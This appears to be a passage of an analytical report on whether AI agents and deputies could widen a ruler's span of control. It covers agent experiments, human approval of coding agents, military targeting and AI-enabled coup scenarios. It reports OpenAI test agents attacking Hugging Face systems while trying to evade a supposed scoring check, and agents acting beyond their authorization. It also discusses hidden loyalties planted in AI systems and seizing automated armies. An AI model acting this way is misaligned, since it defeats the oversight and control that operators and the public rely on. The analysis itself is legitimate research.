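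Sixteen agents is not a natural limit on span. Groups of 4 agents agreed on the right flag about as often as groups of 16, and Pavlova and Tanaka warn against applying their results to real systems. Researchers at City St George's, a university in London, studied how groups of AI agents come to agree on a word. They reported in August 2026 that the group size at which behavior changes depends on the model and on what the agents are deciding.

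The version of the Flag Game closest to a ruler's position had eight observers report to a manager that saw no part of the flag. With the same observers, GPT-5.4 as manager was right 57 percent of the time and GPT-4o about 48 percent. Evidently, a superior who relies only on other people's reports still gains from judging them better.

Large groups are also harder to correct. Pavlova and Tanaka gave one eighth of the agents a piece that clearly identified the flag. This raised accuracy by 40 percent in groups of eight but only about 17 percent in groups of 128.

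They compare the game with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A few agents had wrongly inferred that the scoring program would read their transcripts and reject certain solutions. Others picked up the idea from a shared message board, and trying to evade the supposed check helped motivate the attack. Some agents expressed ethical doubts, but these rarely changed what they did. Williamson's model does not cover this kind of control loss, because it spreads between agents on the same level without an order from a superior.

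### Authority and accountability

In their February 2026 framework paper, *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegation involves transferring authority and responsibility, with clear boundaries, and settling who is accountable for the outcome, as well as splitting up the task. They ask how many AI agents one person can oversee and how many coordinating agents a given number of working agents needs.

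They borrow the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience between crew members can stop them from communicating. The senior person gives too little instruction because he assumes the junior knows the rest, and the junior does not dare to ask. A capable AI agent might likewise give a weaker one a task beyond its abilities, and the weaker one might accept because its training rewards it for agreeing and following instructions. A ruler's AI agents could keep just as quiet without the fear that silenced Stalin's lieutenants.

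Accountability suffers when agents pass on requests without questioning them, so Tomašev and colleagues want agents to stop and query instructions that are permitted but ambiguous in context. Such agents might have asked about the seed grain, though each question takes up a superior's time. They also say that tasks judged by preference, such as designing a logo, need a person to keep stating what they want. Much of what a ruler wants is of this kind. The paper reports no experiment, so it does not show how many questions would be enough.

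### AI agents compared with human subordinates

AI agents can receive the ruler's full order at every link, but the models in the editing experiment had complete instructions each time and still damaged the content. They did attempt the work, whereas Soviet officials returned only 40 percent of secret Politburo papers in 1933 even though they were able to return the rest. The two values of α are not interchangeable, because the editing scores measure competence and the Soviet figure mostly measures willingness.

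A ruler can also keep a complete record of what AI agents do, but somebody has to read it. The agents in the Hugging Face incident exchanged more than 70,000 messages. Reading them at ten seconds each would take a ruler nearly twenty ten-hour days.

Copies of one model might coordinate well because each could predict the others by asking what it would do itself. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (August 2026) tested this with games in which copies had to choose at the same time without communicating. Pairs usually scored higher than self-interested players would at the game's equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing its choice alone. They did best when they had to make the same choice. When the players had to choose differently, several openly available models scored below the equilibrium. In larger teams, most models scored below it once there were three options. In *Zero-Shot Coordination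 among LLM Agents* (2026), agents often failed to settle on a shared convention, and each justified its own as the natural one.

Ten copies that must each send their grain on a different railway line might therefore all request the same one. Human dispatchers would have the same difficulty if they could not talk to each other, but they can usually telephone, and AI agents can also communicate if the ruler's engineers let them. Communication carries its own risk, as the Flag Game showed, because a mistaken copy can persuade the rest.

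Copies also tend to make the same mistakes, and mixing models only partly solves this. The best teams in one version of the Flag Game combined GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which were about equally accurate alone but made mistakes on different pieces. Human subordinates differ without anyone arranging it. If the order to buy grain reached ten human buyers without the line about seed, one or two who knew the farmers might still leave the seed. Ten copies of one model with the same brief would probably buy the seed in all ten regions or in none.

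## Human approval of AI agents in actual use

A ruler could have protected the seed grain by making the ten buyers ask for approval before they bought anything. Someone would then have had to read ten requests, perhaps all at once, and notice what they left out. Programmers who use AI agents to write software have the most experience reviewing such requests, and companies and researchers have measured how they respond. Armies and governments also have officials approve what software proposes, but they have published far fewer figures, even though much more is at stake.

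### One approver as a queue

Suppose one person can judge 20 requests an hour, or one every three minutes. If a request arrived exactly every three minutes and took exactly three minutes, the approver could handle all 20 without delay. Real requests come in bunches. The simplest queueing model assumes that they arrive at random, independently of one another, and that judging times also vary at random, with many short ones and a few long ones. If λ requests arrive per hour and the approver can judge μ, the average time in hours from request to answer, including the judging, is

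$$W = \frac{1}{\mu - \lambda}$$

| Requests per hour | Approver's time taken up | Average time to an answer | Average number of open requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | 6 minutes | 1 |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes | 3 |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 9 |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour | 19 |
| 21 | 100% | grows without end | grows without end |

Going from 10 requests an hour to 15 adds six minutes to the average time between a request and its decision, while going from 18 to 19 adds half an hour. At 19, the long-run average is an hour, which takes days to build up, and it falls to about 32 minutes if every request takes exactly three minutes to judge. At 21, the backlog grows by one request an hour on average and never clears, even if judging times are steadier.

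The escalation formula allowed one ruler 1,000 AI agents, which would send him 20 cases an hour, as many as he can handle. If the cases arrived at random, the queue would never settle at a stable length. With 950 agents, an answer would take an hour on average, and to keep that average to six minutes he could serve only 500. If agents stop work while they wait, the backlog cannot grow forever, because a waiting agent sends nothing new. But the ruler still handles only 20 cases an hour, so any further agents stand idle.

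An approver who receives 40 requests an hour can get the average time from request to decision back to six minutes in three ways. He can judge each request in 72 seconds instead of three minutes, let three in four go ahead without him, or have the agents group their requests in fours, provided he can judge a group in three minutes. All three reduce the average attention that each action gets.

### What users of coding agents approve

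Claude Code is a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic. Until August 2026, its default settings required users to approve each action, such as running a command or changing a file. The figures that follow come from Anthropic, which sells the product.

According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Claude Code users accept 97 percent of permission requests. This does not prove carelessness, because most of the commands are harmless. The company therefore paid 1,053 testers to do a coding task and, partway through, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

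The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users, and people guarding their own files would probably do better. Anthropic also published the result to justify having its own software handle approvals. These doubts apply less to the decline over a session, although the decline could have appeared because the testers who handled the most requests were also the least careful. A ruler who settled 200 cases a day would decide 150 of them after the first 50.

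Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to over 40 percent by a user's 750th session. By June 2026, nearly half of active users of the agent's command-line version had written a standing rule that let certain commands run without approval. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed practically anything.

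Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. (A turn runs from the user's message until the agent stops.) Anthropic takes this as a sign that experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but users can only interrupt when they notice something, and the worst failures may be the hardest to notice, as the survey by Mittal and colleagues suggested. Also, 17 percent of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, which has little to do with control.

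People were less involved in harder tasks. In a sample of almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models, people were involved in some way in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks and 67 percent on complex ones. Long tasks have more steps, so approving each one becomes less practical. Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, although Anthropic warns that it may not be stopping at the right moments.

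Only 0.8 percent of the sampled actions appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. A ruler might therefore decide to require his approval only for those. If a million AI agents made 20 decisions a day and the same share were irreversible, he would get 160,000 requests a day. The share comes from an AI model's classification of traffic dominated by software work, and a government's share could be higher or lower. Even a hundredth of that share would send him 1,600 requests a day, eight times as many as he could handle.

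People seem to pay more attention when an agent groups its requests. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, users reject it 39 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent for single requests. The higher rate suggests that users read plans, but it doesn't measure errors caught, because users may reject a plan after changing their minds or because they prefer another approach. Once a plan is approved, the agent chooses the individual actions and may depart from the plan.

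In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on most individual and small-team subscriptions. In this mode a second AI system checks each action, allows safe ones and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for another way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking the user for approval. In Anthropic's test, the checker stopped 89 percent of the dangerous commands that the company had planted for the testers. On 22 October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other apps the following week. Users can still choose another setting, but for those who don't, the company's engineers decide which actions a person sees. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

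### Code review at a firm that doubled its output

Outside researchers have studied a later kind of approval, the review of a programmer's changes before they become part of a product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records from a software company whose technical chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double each engineer's output within a year. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 proposed changes from January 2024 to April 2026. The company supplied them but took no part in the analysis.

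Output per engineer had nearly doubled by April 2026. The total number of proposed changes had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice the load.

| Share of proposed changes with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
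| Automated review by AI | about 19% | about 84% |

For every 100 changes before, there were now 310. People had reviewed 89 of the original 100 and commented on 39. They reviewed about 211 of the 310 and commented on about 65. Although people reviewed more changes than before, the number that no human reviewed rose from 11 to about 99. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled.

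Changes marked as AI-written also took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to acceptance, after allowing for their size, author and month. A queue of changes awaiting review would cause that delay, but the changes might also be harder. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found the opposite in its sample, where changes from all five agents were accepted faster on average than people's. The paper suggests that agents' changes may be narrower in scope. Changes from four of the five agents also received more comments than people's.

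By the available measures, the company had no more trouble with its code than before. The share of changes that programmers later undid fell slightly, and programmers were no more likely to follow their AI-written changes with a repair than with a new feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but their measures cover only the short term and miss defects that nobody has found yet. The automated reviewers may have replaced the human ones well, or the human reviewers may have caught little to begin with. Faulty software often crashes or fails a test soon after release, but problems with a faulty tax rule can take years to appear, so a ruler could not infer from a year without visible problems that the unread decisions were sound.

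In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) analyzed leading open-source AI projects. They found that human reviewers made fewer comments per line as the volume of code grew, and far fewer still on code from accounts that run fleets of automated agents.

### Engineers with many agents

Companies that build AI describe individuals who direct far more work than any of these reviewers could read. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* quotes an engineer who usually has three or four sessions open at once and checks in when needed. He goes back to approving each step when the work touches other teams. Jarred Sumner, who created Bun, a program for running JavaScript, supervised about 50 AI workflows alone as they rewrote it. If he had divided a ten-hour day equally among them, each would have had 12 minutes. Sumner works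 for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so this example also comes from an insider. A rewrite is also unusually easy to check, because the new program can be compared with the old one.

Anthropic's internal platform has run roughly 30,000 agents at once. That figure does not show how closely anyone supervised them. If each agent requested one approval an hour, and each approval took three minutes, the requests would fully occupy 1,500 people. A company can run that many agents only if most of them rarely request approval.

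OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, agents in the company's research organization ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of a human researcher. That averages about three agents per person, which Sir Ian Hamilton would have thought a fair load for a senior officer. But use varied widely, with the median researcher using more than $600 of computation a day and one at the 90th percentile more than $7,000.

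In OpenAI's data from roughly the first half of 2026, more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The hours describe the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent ran, so the figure cannot be converted into a span of control. OpenAI used an AI system to classify the sessions and left out those with unclear outcomes. Among Anthropic's own staff, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while success on their hardest tasks doubled.

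Agents have also reduced the number of questions some people have to answer. OpenAI reports that attendance fell in 2026 at office hours that several teams held for researchers with broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. But it says people still set research priorities and decide which results to pursue, and planning made up only a tiny share of what its agents wrote.

Bodkin and colleagues doubt that approval means much once the approver no longer understands the work. They cite Anthropic's estimate that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its research and development. Anthropic defines this as Claude doing most of a task from a general request while a person supervises, corrects and approves the output. Bodkin and colleagues point out that this definition does not require the person to understand the output. They also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he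 "barely" looks at raw code anymore.

One proposal is comprehension audits, in which an independent auditor picks a piece of work and asks the people responsible to explain it without help from AI, much as a student defends a thesis. Someone on the team has to know how the work is built and how it behaves, but nobody has to explain the inner workings of a neural network, which the whole field understands poorly. If the team fails, work on that piece stops until the team can pass, and repeated failures suspend the unit's right to release anything. Auditors check only a sample, which keeps the cost modest.

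As far as Bodkin and colleagues know, no AI company has made such audits a condition for continuing its work. A ruler could use them on his ministers and would need to read only the names of those who failed. The ruler's own understanding matters most when he is the final approver, but he would be harder to audit. Although a legislature can question a prime minister, nobody can make a dictator explain what he signed.

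Human approval covers only the actions that agents submit for approval. In July 2026, many OpenAI agents acted outside their authorization during testing.

### Approving targets

Armies use software to suggest targets, which officers then approve. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark up to 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. One of his six anonymous sources, all intelligence officers, said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the target was a man. At that pace, one officer could approve 1,800 targets in a ten-hour day. The sources said the system was wrong in about 10 percent of cases, which would be 180 of those 1,800 if the officer caught none.

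According to the sources, the army estimated the 10 percent error rate by checking several hundred of the system's choices by hand, then gave general permission to rely on the system. A sample of that size can give a good estimate of the average error rate, but it does not identify the wrong names among the rest. The officer with 20 seconds to check each name was the last person who might have found them.

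The Israeli army denied the account, saying that it used no AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives required analysts to examine each target independently. The reply does not establish how officers worked in practice, because an examination required by a directive could still take only 20 seconds. Abraham's sources were anonymous, and no outsider has published logs of the approvals. Other analysts might also have spent hours on a target before a short final approval, although his sources described the opposite.

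American figures are less disputed and come from officers who were pleased with them. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that a US Army targeting officer could sign off up to 80 targets an hour with Maven, a system that picks out possible targets in images and other data, compared with 30 without it. At those rates, each target gets 45 seconds instead of two minutes. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reported, also in 2024, that the officer's formation, the 18th Airborne Corps, aimed to make 1,000 decisions an hour on whether to select or dismiss a target. She also reported that about 20 people using the software could match the output of some 2,000 targeting staff in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those 20 people shared the 1,000 decisions equally, each decision would get 72 seconds.

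The US armed forces say that a person makes every decision to strike, and Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy sets no minimum time for that judgment. A ruler who insisted on approving each strike himself, at 45 seconds apiece, could approve 800 in a ten-hour day if he did nothing else.

### Official decisions and who signs them

Governments have let software make some official decisions but have usually kept a person answerable for it. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, gave the title of minister to an AI system called Diella and said it would gradually take over the award of public contracts. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running Diella, so the formal authority belongs to him.

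Under German law, an authority may issue a fully automated decision only if a specific law allows it and the official would have had no discretion, as with a routine tax assessment. A written decision of this kind needs neither a signature nor an official's name. These provisions suit software that applies fixed rules, but AI agents are most useful in cases that require judgment, where German law still requires a person.

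The Australian government dropped the approver without such a limit in its Robodebt scheme. Ordinary software compared welfare payments with people's averaged annual income, and the government demanded repayment without an official checking each case first. Press reports in early 2017 said that notices had risen from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week. Recipients had to find old payslips themselves to prove that a calculation was wrong. In 2019 the government conceded that debts calculated this way were unlawful.

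The European Union's AI Act relies on human oversight of high-risk systems. Article 14 requires that overseers can understand these systems' abilities and limits, but Bodkin and colleagues note that it does not specify how much they must understand. According to Baum and colleagues, rules and escalation conditions set in advance would arguably satisfy the article even without human review of each action. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. The act exempts military systems.

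In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on a German credit agency whose software scored borrowers. The agency argued that the bank made the loan decision. The court held that the score itself was an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, regardless of who formally granted or refused the credit. By that reasoning, a minister who signs nearly everything his AI agents draft has handed real authority to them and kept only formal authority.

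## The case that AI deputies could replace human lieutenants

Some writers expect AI to go beyond drafting decisions that ministers rubber-stamp and replace the ministers themselves. An AI deputy would decide matters in the ruler's name by working out what the ruler would have decided. Nobody has built one that could run a ministry, so the arguments for and against AI deputies are about future systems.

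### Soldiers and officials without qualms

The fullest case is in Forethought's report on AI-enabled coups, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. They argue that AI systems better than the best human experts could replace the soldiers, officials and workers a ruler depends on, and obey one person. Once in power, that person could replace even the allies who had helped him. They estimate that AI companies could run millions or billions of such systems by 2030, if each used no more computation than a human brain. Robots would do the physical work. A humanoid robot now costs roughly $18 an hour to run, by an estimate the report cites, and could cost less than $1 an hour once mass-produced.

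In an August 2025 interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that people who concentrate power today need supporters, and so need an ideology those supporters can accept, whereas AI systems would follow instructions with "far fewer qualms". He mentioned a military government in Ghana that gave way to a more democratic one because discontent was so widespread. A government with powerful enough AI might replace the people who would not cooperate. Its ruler might also have more time, because keeping fewer supporters takes fewer hours.

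Davidson and his co-authors say that all this requires AI far beyond today's. They also expect strong pressure to build systems that obey the law, not just a leader. They worry that an army will train its AI to follow both the law and the head of state without settling which comes first. They support their case with reasoning and invented scenarios. Their report is mainly about taking and keeping power, which demands less of a ruler's attention than governing does. A ruler who governs through AI deputies needs them to know what he wants as well as to obey him.

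### A chief who can be copied

Dwarkesh Patel (2025), in *What fully automated firms will look like*, describes how an AI might acquire a leader's judgement. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, cannot personally oversee 200,000 employees and hundreds of products. Patel imagines an AI version of Pichai whose copies replace the company's 30,000 middle managers, so that one copy plans a product while another answers a customer. The copies would all have the same goals, with none pursuing its own, and Patel expects "approximately no miscommunication, ever again". A central copy would gather what the others learn, and Patel thinks Google might sensibly spend $100 billion a year on computation for it.

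In Williamson's terms, the span would be enormous and α would be close to 1. Patel says he is 25 percent sure that such firms will work roughly this way.

The AI version of Pichai runs this firm, and the human Pichai has no role in it. Patel warns that the shareholders would know "roughly nothing" about what the AI was doing and would find it harder to control than today's chief executives. A ruler who handed his state to copies of himself would be in the shareholders' position. The copies would also stop resembling him, because they would learn from millions of cases he had never seen. If they disagreed with him about water prices after a year, he could not easily tell whether they had learned something or gone wrong.

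Patel agrees with the essayist Gwern Branwen that planning inside an organization needs some outside measure of success. Shareholders can use profits, but a ruler has no measure as clear.

Economists have a more formal argument that AI will move control to the center. Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no planner could run an economy, because much of the knowledge needed is scattered among people on the spot. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI’s Use of Knowledge in Society*, reply that AI can record much of this knowledge and process more of it than a person can. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, who might run cafés for a chain. Contracts cannot cover everything, so how hard each party works depends partly on what it would have left if the partnership failed. A manager who owns her café could carry on alone, which gives her a reason to learn the neighborhood's tastes.

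Let *m* be the factor by which joint control of both cafés raises the value of a manager's effort, and *a* the share of that effort's value, without joint control, that she could get alone. Under the model's rule for dividing the profit, her incentive to work is sure to be stronger under central ownership if

$$\frac{m}{6} > \frac{1}{6} + \frac{a}{2} \quad\text{or}\quad m > 1 + 3a$$

If she could get a fifth of the value alone, joint control would have to raise it by more than 60 percent. Headquarters also works harder when it owns the cafés, so central ownership is then better overall. But if she cannot pass on her knowledge of the neighborhood, she should own the café, because headquarters gains nothing from owning a café it does not know how to run, and she works less when it does. AI that records what she knows removes this obstacle to central ownership.

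However, an AI system rather than a person could do the thinking at the model's headquarters. In that case, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig have explained why decisions would move to the capital but not why they would move to the ruler.

AI might leave decisions in the provinces rather than move them to the capital. Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, points out that AI could also spread the knowledge that head offices hold. A café owner with good AI could forecast demand and manage stock without a chain's help. Similarly, a provincial governor with good AI might need the capital less. Goldfarb's argument assumes that AI spreads widely. A dictator could try to prevent that, although he would need people to enforce the ban.

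### Four steps from report to exception

Suppose a thousand districts report on their water supplies during a drought. The ruler's AI deputy reads all the reports and sets aside those that need no action. It predicts from his decisions in earlier droughts that he would put cities before farms, so it cuts off irrigation in 600 districts. It refers ten exceptions to him, such as a canal that also supplies a barracks. He spends three minutes on each, or half an hour in total.

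This arrangement passes Simon's test easily, because the deputy takes in a thousand reports and sends up ten. Whether the ruler has governed the other 990 districts depends on how well each step worked.

### Matters on which the ruler has no settled view

A deputy can predict a ruler's choice only if the ruler already leans one way. In 1947 Stalin wanted a deep cut in investment, and Voznesensky persuaded him to soften it. A deputy that perfectly predicted Stalin's wishes would have ordered the deep cut.

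A ruler's wavering also limits how accurate any prediction can be. Suppose he answers the same yes-or-no questions twice, months apart, and gives the same answer 90 percent of the time. Even the best possible deputy would match his next answers only 90 to 95 percent of the time. The figure is 90 percent if he is completely undecided on a few questions, and 95 percent if he is slightly unsure about all of them.

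Forethought's report runs into a similar problem when it asks how AI systems should interpret unclear rules. They could infer what a rule's author meant, but this would let authors act on intentions that nobody else can see. They could instead predict how a committee would rule, or how it would rule if its members were in their right minds and acting in good faith, which the report concedes is harder to define. A ruler who writes all the rules would accept the first method, but he would still have to say whether his deputy should follow what he would decide tonight, when he is tired and angry, or after a week's thought. If he never takes the week, no record can show whether the deputy correctly predicted what he would have decided.

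Tests on ordinary cases would hide a deputy's errors on new kinds of cases. Suppose a million AI agents send 200,000 cases a day to the deputy, and 1 percent are of a new kind. If the deputy correctly predicts the ruler's choice in 99.5 percent of familiar cases and 60 percent of new ones, its overall accuracy is 99.1 percent, but it gets 800 of the 2,000 new cases wrong every day.

The deputy could send all new cases to the ruler, but 2,000 a day is ten times as many as he can handle. A more capable AI would recognize new cases more reliably and explain them faster, but the ruler would still have to form a view on each. Standing rules help more. If the 2,000 cases fell into a hundred types, he could settle each type with one three-minute ruling and finish in five hours, though the deputy would still decide which rule applied to each case.

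The ruler could test the deputy by deciding a sample of cases himself and then comparing its answers with his. He would need to decide first because people tend to approve what is put in front of them, as the users of coding agents did. The test works only where he already has a settled view. Otherwise he forms one during the test, and the result shows only whether the deputy predicted it.

### What the filter leaves out

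The ruler can overrule a bad prediction, but he cannot respond to a report that never reaches him. In a Forethought scenario that shows how dangerous this could be, a group of officers hacks the AI system that advises the armed forces and uses it to tell everyone at once that a coup already has broad support. Davidson explained the logic in the AXRP interview, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers want to be on the winning side, so plotters succeed by making everyone expect them to win, which is why they often seize a radio station first. Controlling the system that filters the ruler's reports would be just as useful to them, because they could keep him calm until the coup was over.

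An AI deputy that filtered information with perfect loyalty would still miss whatever nobody had recorded. Economist Daron Acemoglu's 2023 *Khaleej Times* column, *Would AI-enabled communism work*, cites Hayek's remark that some knowledge "cannot enter into statistics". If that is right, even an extremely powerful language model could not use it. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that the amount of such knowledge is shrinking. Hayek's shopkeeper once knew his customers better than any distant executive, but sales data now let analysts at Walmart's headquarters know them better. Both positions can be right, because purchases leave records while a garrison's grievances may not, and soldiers who fear the ruler have reason to keep their grievances unrecorded.

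Complete logs are the best answer to worries about the filter. If the system keeps every report it sets aside, the ruler can sample them and, after a disaster, find out what he should have seen. This would make an AI filter easier to inspect than a secretary who decides what to mention. Logs do not help with matters that nobody reported, and when one drought alone produces 990 discarded reports a day, another AI system will usually do the searching.

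### A second AI to check the first

A ruler who uses a second AI to check his AI deputy needs a reason to trust the second one. Forethought's report raises this problem for a country with only one leading AI project. Outsiders would know too little to inspect the project's systems, and its own auditing AI might have the same secret loyalty as the systems it audits. Several projects of similar ability could monitor one another, but their models would probably make some of the same mistakes.

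The chain of checkers can end, because each check can be simpler than the work it covers, until the last is something the ruler can verify himself, such as the water level in a reservoir or the number of soldiers in a barracks. One of the report's proposals is a check of this kind. Developers would take a digital fingerprint of a model straight after training and store it in several places, so that anyone could later compare it with the model in use. The comparison would show whether somebody had altered the model, but not whether it was loyal to begin with.

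Checks that a ruler can verify himself tend to cover narrow questions. To answer a broad one, such as whether his deputies governed during a drought as he would have wished, he has to either spend his own time or rely on someone else's judgement.

### The engineers as new lieutenants

People would train the AI systems, run and repair the computers, and keep intruders out. In one of Forethought's invented stories, the American government puts all advanced AI development under a Dr. Reeves. He replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him, and has them build a hidden loyalty to him into every later system, including the army's. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House and Reeves declares himself head of state. Rulers have long faced the same danger from generals with their own armies.

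Such a lieutenant might need to control only part of the army. Davidson told AXRP that 10 percent of the military's AI systems would be enough if the other 90 percent did nothing in a constitutional crisis. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) counts loyal automated armies and bureaucracies among the ways one person could gain extreme power. It also lists ways to capture an automated army, such as instructions planted by insiders, and notes that a cyber-attack could give the attacker command of the army as well as disable it.

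Recent events give the point about access some support. In 2026 Anthropic restricted its Claude Mythos model, which can find and exploit software vulnerabilities by itself, and gave access to selected companies, such as Apple and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could strengthen their defenses. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post Mythos*, a forum post from that spring, argues that this made a private company the judge of who could defend themselves, and that plotters would therefore try to pressure, co-opt or infiltrate whoever controlled access to the best AI. The post also argues that such models reduce the number of people needed to cause serious disruption, but it does not suggest that the number falls to zero. The post is one person's argument, and the model's release shows only that a few people controlled access to it.

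*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) goes further and argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because machines are not loyal in any human sense and a state cannot try or jail an AI agent that turns against it. The first point is weak, because a ruler needs a deputy that does what he wants, whether or not it feels anything. The second matters more, because rulers keep human subordinates in line largely through fear. A ruler who cannot frighten his AI deputies has to frighten the people who build them, so he still has human lieutenants to manage.

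AI might eventually do the maintenance too. In its report, Forethought expects AI to take over AI research and, with robots, most physical work, which would free the ruler from relying on human engineers. Each generation of AI would then build the next, and could pass on a hidden loyalty without any person knowing. Forethought thinks planting such a loyalty unnoticed in a prominent system would be very difficult today because the work takes many people. Full automation would remove the danger these people pose to the ruler, but also the protection they give him against hidden loyalties.

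### The comparison with human lieutenants

Human lieutenants already have all these faults. They guess what the ruler wants, as Greiser did, and they decide what he hears. Unlike a well-built AI deputy, they also usually have ambitions of their own. An AI deputy that misjudges one case in a hundred may serve a ruler much better than a minister who misjudges one in ten and wants to replace him. For ordinary administration, this is the best reply to doubts about AI deputies, and it may well be decisive.

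The case for replacing human ministers with AI deputies is less convincing for rare disasters. A ruler who dismisses one of ten ministers keeps the other nine, but if copies of one AI deputy held all ten posts, a fault in that deputy would leave him with nobody to run the country until engineers fixed it. Human ministers can also argue with him. He could instruct an AI deputy to do the same, but he could cancel the instruction whenever he disliked the arguments.

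### Where the bottleneck could move

Even if AI deputies took over the work of lieutenants, the ruler's limited attention could still cause delays in at least four places, each of which would leave different signs.

| Where the limit would be | What an observer would see |
|---|---|
| Stating aims | Deputies carry out orders exactly, but the ruler keeps reversing the results. Work waits longest for him to say what he wants. |
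| Choosing what reaches him | Random checks of discarded reports find matters he would have wanted to see. He learns of crises from foreign news before his own system reports them. |
| Checking results | Deputies finish far more work each year, while the number of results that anyone inspects stays about the same. Serious errors surface late and by accident. |
| Maintaining the systems | He spends more and more time with a few engineers and suppliers, gives relatives posts among them, and sets them to watch one another. |

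The argument about stating aims is the strongest, because no deputy, however capable, can look up a preference that the ruler has not formed. This argument matters less for a ruler who cares about only a few things and is content to leave the rest to his deputies. The argument about checking is nearly as strong for results that take years to appear, such as the effects of a school reform, but much weaker for results that anyone can count. The argument about maintenance is good for the next generation of systems but weakens as AI takes over more of the work. The argument about reports that never reach the ruler is the hardest to judge, since better sensors would reduce the problem and frightened subjects would increase it.

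Some of these signs have other explanations. A ruler may reverse a result to shift the blame for it, and Stalin had his subordinates watch one another without any AI. Evidence that deputies had removed the limit on a ruler's span of control would have to be broader. The number of matters settled in his name would rise many times over while his working hours stayed the same. When he decided new cases without seeing the deputies' answers, his decisions would match theirs about as often as on old cases. Inspectors with their own sources would find the results he had asked for, and no small group of engineers could stop or redirect the system. Companies will probably supply the first such evidence, because a chief executive can also check his AI deputies' performance against the accounts.
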